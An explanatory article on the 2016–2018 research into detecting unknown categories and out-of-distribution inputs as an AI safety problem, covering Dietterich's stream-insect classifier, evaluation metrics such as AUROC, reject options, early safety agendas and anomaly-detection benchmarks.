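# Detecting Unknown Categories and Out-of-Distribution Inputs as AI Safety Research, 2016–2018

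## What happens when a classifier meets a category it was never taught?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, for example photographs into species or emails into spam and ordinary mail. Its designers fix the list of categories before training. When an input belongs to none of them, an ordinary classifier still returns one of them, sometimes with high confidence. Open category detection is the task of catching such inputs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the related task of catching inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Between 2016 and 2018, a small group of machine-learning researchers, including Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University and Dan Hendrycks, treated both as safety problems. They worried that software for driving cars or managing a power grid would sooner or later face things that its model of the world leaves out,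 the "unknown unknowns".

A classifier is trained on labelled examples. Theorists treat these as random draws from a probability distribution, P_train, and the inputs the trained classifier later receives as draws from a second distribution, P_test. Dietterich (2017) pointed out in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, his published AAAI presidential address, that learning theory's guarantees hold only when the two distributions are equal. The distributions differ if, for example, the test data contain a new category. A classifier works in a closed world if every input belongs to a category seen in training, and in an open world if some inputs do not.

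The closed-world assumption rarely holds in species recognition. Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) give several reasons in *Open-Insect*, a large set of moth photographs for testing detectors. Biologists have yet to describe an estimated 86 percent of land species. Of the two million or so species they have described, only 65 percent have a record in GBIF, a database that pools sightings from many platforms. Users also often train a classifier on the checklist for one region, so even a well-documented moth from another region is new to it.

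Discriminative training, the usual method, makes the problem worse. It learns boundaries that separate the known categories, and those boundaries divide up the whole space of possible inputs, so even regions with no training examples are assigned to a known category. Generative training instead models what each category looks like individually, but Dietterich notes that discriminative training has repeatedly been more accurate on the known categories, which is why nearly everyone uses it.

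### The stream insects

Dietterich's example came from work at Oregon State. Scientists judge the health of a freshwater stream partly by its insects, and the US Environmental Protection Agency runs a yearly survey of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies. Collectors bring in netfuls of specimens, and an expert has to identify each one at least to genus, which takes a long time. The Oregon State group trained a vision system to do this from photographs, using 54 categories that covered most of the stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies of the Pacific Northwest.

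The system did well on a separate test set, but the group then considered running it on real net samples, which also contain leaves, twigs, worms and other species of bug. The system could only choose among 54 answers, so it was certain to misclassify all of these. It would record a twig as a stonefly or a mayfly, and the count that scientists use to judge the stream would be wrong.

Dietterich reports that strange objects sometimes land near the boundaries between categories, where the classifier's confidence is low. But when the group tried a rule that rejected low-confidence answers, the equal error rate was above 20 percent, which Dietterich called "unacceptably high". Raising the confidence cut-off rejects more known insects, while lowering it accepts more novel objects; the equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where the two kinds of mistake are equally frequent. At that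 setting, the rule rejected more than 20 percent of the images from the 54 known groups as novel and accepted more than 20 percent of the novel objects as known insects. Suppose a sample of 1,000 specimens contains 200 foreign objects. At an error rate of exactly 20 percent, 40 of them would be counted as known insects, and the expert would receive 320 rejects, half of them ordinary insects that the system should have handled.

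Dietterich's slides *Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which give 29 insect classes instead of 54, help to explain the failure. The group at first used monochrome images because tests had shown that colour was unnecessary for telling the known classes apart, but colour turned out to be very useful for spotting novel classes. A feature that doesn't help separate the known insects from one another may still separate all of them from a leaf.

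### Wrong answers, foreign inputs and new categories

Writers on detection often conflate three tasks. Misclassification detection means predicting that the classifier's answer on an ordinary input is wrong, as when a blurred photograph of a stonefly from one of the 54 groups leads the system to name a similar genus. OOD detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, as when someone gives the insect system a picture of a street sign. Open category detection means deciding whether an input belongs to a category absent from the training data, such as a stonefly from a 55th group in the same tray, photographed with the same apparatus as the others. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) call an input from an absent category an alien and an input from a known category nominal.

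Researchers draw the boundaries of OOD detection differently. Chen and colleagues use it as an umbrella term that covers both new categories and what they call covariate shift, where the categories stay the same but the inputs look different, for instance because of a new camera. They add that most recent OOD methods are aimed at new categories. Liu and colleagues drew a sharper line in 2018. They described OOD work as assuming that the test data come from a completely different distribution, whereas their aliens are mixed in with ordinary specimens.

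Misclassification detection and OOD detection are easy to confuse because they are evaluated with the same arithmetic. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) gives the same formula for both and changes only the label, which is "the classifier was wrong" for misclassification detection and "the input is an outlier" for OOD detection. But the labels can conflict. If a classifier correctly names a known stonefly under unfamiliar lighting, an OOD detector should flag the input and a misclassification detector should not.

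### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most detectors give each input *x* an anomaly score *A(x)*, higher for stranger inputs, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold *τ*. In the design Dietterich describes, the detector runs before the classifier, which answers only if there is no alarm. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, note that a separate filter of this kind works with any classifier and can be added to an existing one. Its weakness is that it has no access to the classifier's mistakes.

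A false alarm is an alarm on a nominal input, and a missed alarm is an alien that raises no alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of nominals that raise an alarm, and the detection rate, or recall, is the share of aliens that do. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never lower it.

Take ten specimens, five nominal and five alien, with invented scores from two detectors:

| Specimen | Status | Detector A | Detector B |
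|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | alien | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Twig | alien | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Worm | alien | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Beetle | alien | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Stonefly of an untaught genus | alien | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Known stonefly, damaged | nominal | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Known stonefly | nominal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Known caddisfly | nominal | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Known mayfly | nominal | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Another known mayfly | nominal | 0.20 | 0.20 |

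With the threshold at 0.65, detector A raises an alarm only on the leaf, twig, worm and beetle, so its detection rate is 80 percent and its false alarm rate is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 causes false alarms on two of the five known insects and catches nothing new. The detector catches the untaught stonefly only when the threshold is below 0.10, where it also raises an alarm on every known insect.

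The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots this trade-off, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis, the detection rate on the vertical axis, and one point for each threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarizes it in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen alien scores higher than a randomly chosen nominal, so random scores would give 50 percent on average. One can calculate it here by comparing each of the five aliens with each of the five nominals, which makes 25 pairs. Under detector A, four aliens score higher than all five nominals and the fifth scores higher than none, so 20 of the 25 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 80 percent.

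Detector B also has an AUROC of 80 percent, because each of its five aliens outscores four of the five nominals, which again makes 20 pairs. But the two detectors perform differently in use. If the laboratory tolerates no false alarms, A catches four of the five aliens and B catches none, because the damaged stonefly has B's highest score. If the laboratory insists on catching every alien, B raises one false alarm and A raises five.

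A higher AUROC does not remove the problem. If 5 percent of nominals score above every alien and the other 95 percent score below every alien, the AUROC is 95 percent, but a threshold that limits false alarms to 1 percent will miss every alien.

Real detectors show the same effect, though less extreme. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared insect detectors on images from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The Extended method had a slightly higher AUROC than MixOE, 95.5 percent against 95.0. But with each threshold set for a true positive rate of 95 percent, MixOE had the lower false positive rate, 17.9 percent against 22.8. A third method, Mahalanobis++, had an AUROC of only 90.9 percent, but its false positive rate was 22.0 percent, about the same as Extended's.

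Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticise the field for judging detectors with so little regard for the threshold, and propose a measure that penalises poor separation between the two groups of scores. AUROC is still a reasonable way to choose between detectors. When Chen and colleagues fixed the false alarm rate at 5 percent, reasoning that few taxonomists are available to check alarms, the detectors with higher AUROC on one set of moths also tended to catch more of the unfamiliar species from Panama. But AUROC does not show how many inputs from unknown categories a laboratory will miss at its chosen threshold, and Liu and colleagues complained in 2018 that evaluations of open category detection typically did not measure this directly.

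### Rejection and open space

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea that a classifier may decline to answer to C.-K. Chow's work in 1957. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rejection rule and the relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in its modern form. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*. If the most probable category has probability *p*, the expected loss from answering is 1 − *p*, so the classifier should reject whenever *p* is at most 1 − *c*. For example, if *c* is 0.1, the classifier answers only when it is more than 90 percent sure.

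Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct, but those probabilities cover only the known categories and add up to one, which leaves none for anything else. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the model cannot reliably tell the known answers apart, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training data, and they cite work on novelty rejection from 1985 onwards. A later survey, *Learning and the Unknown*, also distinguishes uncertain inputs from unknown ones. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity. Liu and colleagues observe that one can easily construct cases where a classifier with a reject option is confidently wrong about an input from an unknown category and never abstains.

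In 2013 Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave what they describe as the first formalization of the problem for computer vision. They focused on the support vector machine, then a standard classifier, which in its linear form separates two categories with a flat plane. If the plane has dogs on one side and birds and frogs on the other, the "dog" side extends without limit, so a raccoon that falls on that side is labelled "dog" even if it is far from any training picture. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known data open space, and argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a label there. They define open space risk as the fraction of the space labelled "dog" that is open space, and propose that training minimise this risk together with the ordinary error on the training data. Their algorithm, the 1-vs-set machine,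 adds a second plane parallel to the first, so that "dog" covers a slab instead of half of the space. The slab still extends without limit in the directions along the planes, and they present the algorithm only as a step toward a solution.

They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training categories / (test categories + target categories))

Openness is about 18 percent for a system that learns 54 categories, has to recognise those 54, and meets 108 in use. It is zero when the test categories are only the ones the system learned.

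The idea of open space fits the leaf and the twig much better than the stonefly of an untaught genus, which may lie right beside the known genera. Chen and colleagues measured the difference for a classifier of moths from northeastern North America, using the network's top probability as the detection score. The AUROC was 94.3 percent for creatures other than moths, 93.6 for Australian moths, and 86.7 for untaught moths from the same region and its surroundings. Tan and colleagues likewise write that the hardest unknown insect species to detect resemble only a few of the known ones, and that the classifier can mistake them for one of those with full confidence.

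## What did "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" mean in the safety agendas of the time?

Dietterich told the story of the stream insects in his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Phoenix in February 2016, which *AI Magazine* printed in autumn 2017. He defines known unknowns as uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns as aspects that its models leave out. If a medical program gives a patient a 70 percent chance of flu and a 30 percent chance of pneumonia, which of the two the patient has is a known unknown. A new disease missing from the program's list would be an unknown unknown. The new disease is Dietterich's own example, from a 2015 video interview, Communications of the ACM's *Rise of Concerns about AI*, in which he called robustness to unknown unknowns "the big challenge".

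In the address, Dietterich divided the history of AI into three periods. From 1958 to 1984, researchers studied "known knowns": theorem proving, chess and checkers, and planning in toy worlds made of blocks. Nothing about a chess game is hidden, so a program is unsure of the best move only because it has not searched far enough. From about 1980, researchers took on "known unknowns", problems such as medical diagnosis where the facts themselves are uncertain, and Judea Pearl and colleagues found practical ways to put probabilities on large sets of variables. This work was still dominant in 2016. Dietterich believed that a third period, of "unknown unknowns", had just begun.

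### Why no model is complete

Dietterich gave two reasons why building better models would never be enough. The first is that nobody can model everything, a difficulty AI researchers had long ago split into two problems. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition an action depends on. For example, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts to start, but it also needs a tail pipe with no potato in it. The ramification problem is that nobody can list every consequence of an action.

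The second reason is that a complete model would need too much data. Dietterich summarised the theory of machine learning roughly as

error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size

By this rule, a designer who makes a model a hundred times more complex to cover more of the world needs about a hundred times as much data to keep the error rate the same.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a research agenda by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, describes a similar limit. Even if a learning system can use any computer program as its model of the world, with finite data it can only learn programs up to a certain length, and the program that describes nature may be longer.

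Dietterich concluded that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world. This is slightly overstated, since a chess program has a complete model of the rules of chess, but it is hard to dispute for a self-driving car or a camera pointed at whatever comes out of a stream.

### Five kinds of robustness and eight ideas

Dietterich was worried about self-driving cars, surgical robots, automated stock trading, control of the power grid and autonomous weapons, where mistakes are harder to manage than those of a personal assistant or an advertising system. Trading programs act too fast for people to check each trade. A single flaw copied across a force of battlefield robots could be devastating, and he favoured a treaty banning offensive autonomous weapons.

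He listed five things that such systems must be robust to: errors by their human operators, wrongly specified goals, cyberattacks, errors in their models, and aspects of the world that their models omit. He was most interested in the omissions, because they would remain even if engineers solved everything else. The address covers only model errors and omissions, and presents four ideas for each.

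| For | Idea | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Known unknowns | Robust optimization | Choosing the plan that does best when an imagined adversary may change the model's numbers within a fixed budget |
| Known unknowns | Regularization | Penalising complexity in training, so that the model does not merely memorise its examples |
| Known unknowns | Risk-sensitive objectives | Judging a plan by, say, its worst 10 percent of outcomes instead of its average |
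| Known unknowns | Robust inference | Treating the model's own probabilities as uncertain |
| Unknown unknowns | Detecting model failures | Finding out that the model is inadequate before the system acts on it |
| Unknown unknowns | Causal models | Learning causes instead of correlations, because causal knowledge transfers better to new settings |
| Unknown unknowns | Portfolio methods | Combining several methods, so that one can succeed where another fails |
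| Unknown unknowns | Expanding the model | Adding knowledge about more of the world, at the risk of adding errors too |

The imagined adversary can change a known unknown, such as a journey time that the designer wrote down, but it cannot introduce an unknown unknown, such as an object on the road for which the model has no variable.

The idea of detecting model failures led to the work on open categories. Dietterich asked whether one can discover that a model is inadequate before it causes a serious error. He distinguished two versions of this task, which differ in how much evidence the detector may collect before it must decide.

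In change-point detection, the inputs come from the training distribution for a while and then shift to another one. The standard method runs a statistical test of whether the latest *k* inputs and the *k* before them could have come from the same source. Suppose *k* is 50 and the lens of the insect camera fogs up. After 50 foggy images, the test compares a foggy batch with a clear one, and the difference should be obvious. Detection can therefore lag behind the shift by up to *k* inputs. A laboratory can photograph 50 insects again, but a car that misreads 50 images may crash before the test detects the shift.

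Batches also help little when a tray of stoneflies contains a single twig, because one twig hardly changes the statistics of 50 images. Open category detection has to judge each input by itself, which Dietterich says makes it particularly challenging.

The right response to the alarm also depends on the kind of change. If only the look of the inputs has changed, methods for covariate shift can adapt the classifier. Domain adaptation handles broader changes by looking for features that the old and new settings share. Dietterich recommended these methods only for changes that bring no new categories.

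### The grants of 2015

Some of the money for this research came from an AI safety programme. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. It recommended $200,000 for Dietterich's project, "Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation". Kumar (2016) describes the project's aims in a profile, *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*.

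For supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, the team promised to extend a method called conformal prediction. A conformal predictor returns a set of categories instead of a single one, large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent. A blurred stonefly might get a set of three genera. But no set drawn from the 54 insect groups can contain the right answer for a twig, so the team proposed adding scores from an anomaly detector to the method. Ideally the twig would then get an empty set, which amounts to giving no answer.

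For reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, the team promised algorithms that act to minimise the risk from unknown unknowns. The whole project followed the principle that a system should record as many variables as possible, because an anomaly or a side effect cannot show up in a variable that nobody measures. The insect group had encountered this problem when it did without colour.

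In the project summary, Dietterich's team also wanted systems to first make sure their actions avoid unsafe outcomes and only then maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The usual method is to maximise expected utility without that first step. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route worth 10 points, with a 1 percent chance of an accident worth −200, or a slow and safe route worth 6. The fast route's expected utility is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9, so the robot takes it under the usual method. Under the safety-first rule, the robot takes the slow route.

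A planner can rule out only the accidents that its model contains. In a later interview that Kumar includes in the profile, Dietterich described a plan in which the agent would use a learned model to look ahead. If it foresaw a state that the detector rated as alien, it would take safety actions and ask a person for help. Treating unfamiliar states as dangerous seems sensible, but the agent would be only as safe as its detector, and a detector with many false alarms would make it ask for help constantly.

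In the same round, the Future of Life Institute recommended $255,160 for Percy Liang of Stanford University. In the project description, *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, Liang proposed to train models that perform well under the worst case in a "safe" family of conditions, develop algorithms that infer the process behind the data, and test a system's assumptions while it runs, with a fallback when they fail. In Dietterich's terms, training for the worst case deals with known unknowns, since somebody has to define the family in advance, while the test during operation is for conditions outside that family.

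### Distributional change in *Concrete Problems*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in June 2016, four months after the address. Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design, and used a fictional cleaning robot to illustrate five research problems related to them. One is distributional change, where the robot's surroundings differ from those it was trained in. A robot that has learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals might use them in an office. If it has never seen a pet, it might try to wash one with soap.

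"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) notes that people make mistakes when they first fly an aeroplane or look after children, and that recognising their own ignorance helps them, though this skill is often rare. Machine-learning systems have the same difficulty. Some of the paper's authors had trained speech recognisers on clean recordings and found that they did very badly on noisy ones, often with high confidence in the wrong answers.

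High confidence makes such errors more dangerous because it removes the reason to check. If a program is very confident in a wrong diagnosis, nobody flags the case for a doctor. An agent running a power grid might overload it because it wrongly but confidently perceives a shortage in one region. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* therefore sets two goals for a model trained on a distribution *p₀* and used on a different one, *p\**. The model should often perform well on *p\**, and when it performs badly there should be some sign, so that the system can act conservatively or ask a person.

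"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviews several families of methods, and the best known shows why new categories are so hard to handle. It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change in frequency but the right answer for any given input stays the same. The method estimates the error rate in use by weighting each training example *x* by its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training, *p\*(x)/p₀(x)*. Suppose 90 percent of the training photographs show daylight and 10 percent show dusk, and the classifier gets 2 percent of the daylight pictures and 20 percent of the dusk pictures wrong. Its error rate in training conditions is 3.8 percent. If daylight and dusk are equally common in use, each daylight picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each dusk picture a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted error rate is 11 percent, which is the correct rate for the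 new conditions.

But if the training data contain no night pictures, *p₀(x)* is zero for every such picture and there is nothing to reweight. The same is true of an insect from an untaught genus if nothing like it appeared in training. Amodei and colleagues warn that even when *p₀(x)* is not zero, the estimate varies wildly unless the two distributions are close. They also object that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption, which is a serious fault in a safety method because the system may fail without any sign.

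They were more hopeful about unsupervised risk estimation, which means estimating a model's error rate on new, unlabelled data. If the new data look nothing like the old, the method only has to report that the error rate is probably large, not find the right answers. It also needs assumptions, for instance that certain sources of error are independent.

Amodei and colleagues then asked what a system should do after it detects a problem. The natural response is to ask a person, but in an emergency there may be no time, and for a complicated output it may be unclear what to ask. Other researchers had worked on conservative fallback policies, but they knew of no work that combined these policies with the detection of out-of-distribution failures.

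The main experiment suggested in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was to train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that its confidence would also match its accuracy on noisy and accented speech. This problem is narrower than that of the robot that tries to wash a pet with soap, because an accent changes how known words sound, while the pet belongs to a category the robot never learned. The paper discusses both under the heading of distributional change.

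### Earlier agendas

Horvitz (2008) took up the open world before Dietterich did, also as AAAI president. His presidential address, *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, called for AI to move beyond its closed-world methods. He wanted agents that could prosper despite being unavoidably incomplete in what they sense, how they reason and what they represent. His programme is broader than Dietterich's because it also covers agents that perceive poorly or run out of time to reason. Horvitz's abstract describes the aim as understanding open-world intelligence, whereas by 2016 Dietterich was arguing from the harm that an incomplete model could do.

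Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out the research agenda behind an open letter of January 2015. In one version, they thank Dietterich and Horvitz for feedback. They divide robustness research into verification (did the engineers build the system right?), validity (did they build the right system?), security and control. They explain that a verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the theorem is correct, the system can still do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement.

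For the stream insects, φ might be "every specimen belongs to one of the 54 groups" and ψ might be "the count is accurate". A twig makes φ false, so the proof no longer guarantees ψ. In these terms, an unknown unknown is a way for φ to be false. The short-term priority closest to Dietterich's detector is listed under "control", where Russell and colleagues ask for research on identifying when a machine should hand over to a person.

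They also doubted statistical guarantees. Learning theory offers "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds, which guarantee with a chosen probability that the error stays within a chosen limit. They pointed out that these bounds mostly apply to somewhat unrealistic settings, such as training on independent examples from a single distribution, and that even there they need "prohibitively large sample sizes" to be meaningful. A PAC guarantee for open categories would have to address both problems.

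### A second meaning: confident errors

Other researchers used "unknown unknowns" in a different sense. In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Josh Attenberg, Panagiotis Ipeirotis and Foster Provost used it for cases that a model gets wrong with such high confidence that nobody thinks to check them. They paid people to find such cases. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, including Horvitz, used the term the same way in 2017. Their example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats, which confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

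An unknown unknown in Dietterich's sense is something missing from the model, while in the other sense it is an error the model makes with high confidence. Suppose a program that has learned 20 diseases diagnoses three patients. Anna has a new disease, and the program's top guess has a probability of only 30 percent, so a doctor reviews the case. Ben has pneumonia, one of the 20, but the program diagnoses bronchitis with 98 percent confidence and nobody checks. Carla has the new disease, and the program diagnoses flu with 98 percent confidence. Anna's case is an unknown unknown only in Dietterich's sense, Ben's only in the other sense, and Carla's in both.

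Anna's disease is an unknown unknown only in Dietterich's sense, and Ben's misdiagnosis only in the sense Attenberg and Lakkaraju use. Carla's case is one in both senses. A rule that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor catches Anna's case but misses the other two. An anomaly detector may catch Anna's and Carla's cases if the new disease has unusual symptoms, but nothing about Ben's would trigger it if he is an ordinary pneumonia patient. Catching his misdiagnosis requires misclassification detection.

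The two groups gave similar causes, since Lakkaraju and colleagues also blamed incomplete models and training data that did not match the cases encountered in use. But the white dog belongs to a category the classifier was trained on, so a method that finds white dogs may not find new species.

### Does a detector make the unknown known?

Suppose the insect laboratory installs an anomaly detector with a threshold, and the detector flags a twig. One could object that the twig is now a known unknown, and that the system was never dealing with unknown unknowns.

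Detecting unfamiliar inputs turns only part of an unknown unknown into a known unknown, which Dietterich defines as an uncertainty that the system represents. The detector checks whether an input is unlike the training data, and engineers can try to estimate how often it is wrong. Whether something foreign has arrived is then a known unknown, but what has arrived is still outside the model, and the right response may depend on it. In Kumar's profile, Dietterich gives the example of a self-driving car. Braking for an unidentified object seems prudent, but if the object is a blanket of snow on an icy day, the car has to consider the ice and the drivers behind it. He generally advises taking energy out of the system, which is reasonable when one doesn't know what one is facing, but sometimes wrong.

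The objection also applies only to inputs that raise an alarm. An alien that scores below the threshold remains unknown, and engineers cannot easily count such misses. Dietterich explains that nobody has labelled examples of every kind of alien, and that a team that had them would train the classifier on them.

The term "unknown unknowns" was also ambiguous about whether the designers or the system lacked the knowledge. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement of July 2015, Dietterich described unknown unknowns as aspects that the designers "have not anticipated at all". In the address, they are aspects missing from the system's models. The insect group knew that nets bring up twigs and could have photographed some to train the program on a 55th category, so twigs fit only the second definition. A species that no biologist has described fits both.

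Researchers can test only the weaker definition, the one about models, because whoever runs an experiment has to choose the alien categories and has therefore anticipated them. A good result is evidence about categories that the experimenter deliberately left out. Extending it to categories that nobody foresaw requires assuming that they behave similarly.

### Mistakes, cyberattacks and runaway machines

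Dietterich approached the problem as an engineer worried about software failure. *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015), a press release from Dietterich's university, reported his view that mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks were more realistic dangers than machines that become super powerful and run amok. "The biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work," he said. He considered self-aware machines bent on exterminating people closer to science fiction than to fact.

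In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) urged computer scientists to concentrate on five nearer risks: bugs, cyberattacks, systems that follow instructions too literally, badly managed handovers between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth. Unforeseen situations come under bugs, and as a possible remedy they suggested a separate process that checks the system's actions against the designers' intentions and intervenes or raises an alert. They thought that an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever cleverer machines, ran counter to what was known about the limits of computation. But they still wanted research on how people might lose control of AI, even if the risk was very small and far off, and they noted that a system in charge of weapons or financial markets could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent.

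People who took the long-term risk more seriously paid for some of the same work. Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 to the 2015 grant round as part of its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Russell and colleagues argued that a non-negligible chance of machines surpassing people at most cognitive tasks was enough to justify a modest investment in robustness, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligence could make the discussion needlessly speculative, but they expected the basic problems to matter more as systems gained autonomy. They also noted that engineers might use trained models for the safety checks themselves. A check of whether a route is clear could then fail silently on unfamiliar data, when it is most needed.

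However, detection addresses only some of the fears about long-term AI risk. Dietterich and Horvitz observed that many stories of out-of-control superintelligence are variations on the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which someone gives a badly worded order and gets exactly what it says. In their example, a car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles an hour. If the road is familiar, a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have nothing to flag.

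## What did the first tests of rejection and anomaly detection show?

In one of its first tests under its 2015 grant, the Oregon State team evaluated conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels. The team had promised to extend this method to unfamiliar inputs.

### Conformal prediction and its promise

The user first picks a nonconformity score, which measures how poorly an input fits a proposed label. A common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to that label.

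To calibrate the predictor, the user computes the score of each labelled example in a set not used for training, paired with its true label. With 99 calibration photographs and a target of 95 percent, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. For a new photograph, the predictor returns every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.8, the set contains every genus with a probability of at least 20 percent. A blurred stonefly with probabilities of 45, 30, 15 and 10 percent for four genera would get a set containing the first two.

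The guarantee holds because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 95, and in all those cases the set contains the true label. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, because the method then returns large sets.

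The argument fails for a twig because none of the 54 insect labels is correct. If the classifier spreads its probability so thinly that every genus falls below 20 percent, the set is empty, as it should be. But if it gives one genus 90 percent, the set contains only that genus, as it would for a clear photograph of a real stonefly.

The Oregon State team measured how often this happens. According to Kumar's profile of the project, they scored each method on "ambiguity", which is zero for a classifier that always returns a single correct label. They applied conformal prediction to deep networks and to random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. When all test inputs belonged to known categories, the method achieved its stated accuracy and rarely returned an empty set.

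The random forest did worse on novel categories the more training data it had. It became very confident that the novel examples belonged to known categories, and the results were "terrible", according to the profile. The team saw a similar effect when they gave sprites from the computer game NetHack to a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks.

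This is probably because more data makes the trees agree more closely on the boundaries between known categories, so fewer inputs of any kind get a split vote. Calibration cannot correct this because every calibration example comes from a known category.

The profile gives no error rates for the test. The team was preparing a paper on the test for the 2017 AAAI conference, but the profile, which also covers work from 2018, lists only a different paper under publications. The result is therefore best treated as an informal report.

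### The Isolation Forest

To recognise a twig, the team needed a score that did not come from the classifier. They chose the Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector that Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced in 2008. It is based on the idea that random cuts through the data will isolate an unusual point sooner than an ordinary one.

The algorithm builds a tree by picking one measurement at random, such as body length, and cutting the data at a random value between the smallest and the largest. It then cuts each of the two parts in the same way, and continues until every point is alone. The number of cuts on the way to a point is its path length. A forest is a large number of such trees, and the anomaly score depends on a point's average path length across all of them:

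score = 2^(−average path length / c(n))

Here *c(n)* is the average path length expected among *n* points. A point with that path length scores 0.5, and a point that takes fewer cuts to isolate scores closer to 1.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived an exact formula for the average path length when there is only one measurement. For five insects with lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 millimetres, where *c(n)* is about 2.57, it gives these values:

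| Length (mm) | Average path length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.69 |

The first cut falls somewhere between 1 and 10 millimetres. Six of those nine millimetres lie between the fourth insect and the fifth, so the first cut isolates the long insect two times out of three.

The example also shows that the Isolation Forest is weaker at detecting anomalies in the middle of the range, because isolating them takes at least one cut on each side, while a point at the end needs only one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that it is less sensitive to central anomalies than a detector that measures the distance to a point's nearest neighbours. An insect from a genus the classifier was not taught would be such an anomaly if its measurements fell between those of two known genera.

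Each cut also uses only one measurement. The Oregon State team found that randomly rotating the data before building each forest helped when the measurements were highly correlated. Others have continued to refine the method, for instance in *RIFT* (2026).

### Comparing eight detectors

The team had reasons for choosing the Isolation Forest. Most papers on anomaly detection tested a new method on only a handful of datasets, which made it hard to know whether the method was good or the datasets were easy. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) ran a much larger comparison in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*. They divided each of 19 public datasets into nominal and anomalous points, usually by category, and built 25,685 tests from them. The tests varied in how rare the anomalies were, how closely they resembled the nominal points, how tightly they clustered, and how many irrelevant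 measurements the data contained.

They ran eight detectors on every test and discarded the 41 percent of tests on which no detector had an AUROC clearly better than chance. The table gives average AUROC in percent. They took the averages on a logarithmic scale and then converted them back. For the last column, they added irrelevant measurements until the average distance between points doubled.

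| Detector | A point is anomalous if ... | All tests | No added irrelevant measurements | Many added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | few random cuts isolate it | 74.8 | 78.8 | 69.2 |
| Gaussian mixtures | it is improbable under a mixture of bell curves | 72.5 | 79.4 | 61.2 |
| Local outlier factor | it is farther from its neighbours than they are from theirs | 72.4 | 76.5 | 65.0 |
| Kernel density | few data points lie around it | 72.2 | 80.6 | 63.4 |
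| Angle-based | the other points all lie in similar directions from it | 72.1 | 79.7 | 60.9 |
| LODA | it is improbable in many random projections | 70.3 | 75.1 | 64.1 |
| One-class SVM | it lies outside a boundary around most of the data | 63.8 | 63.8 | 64.0 |
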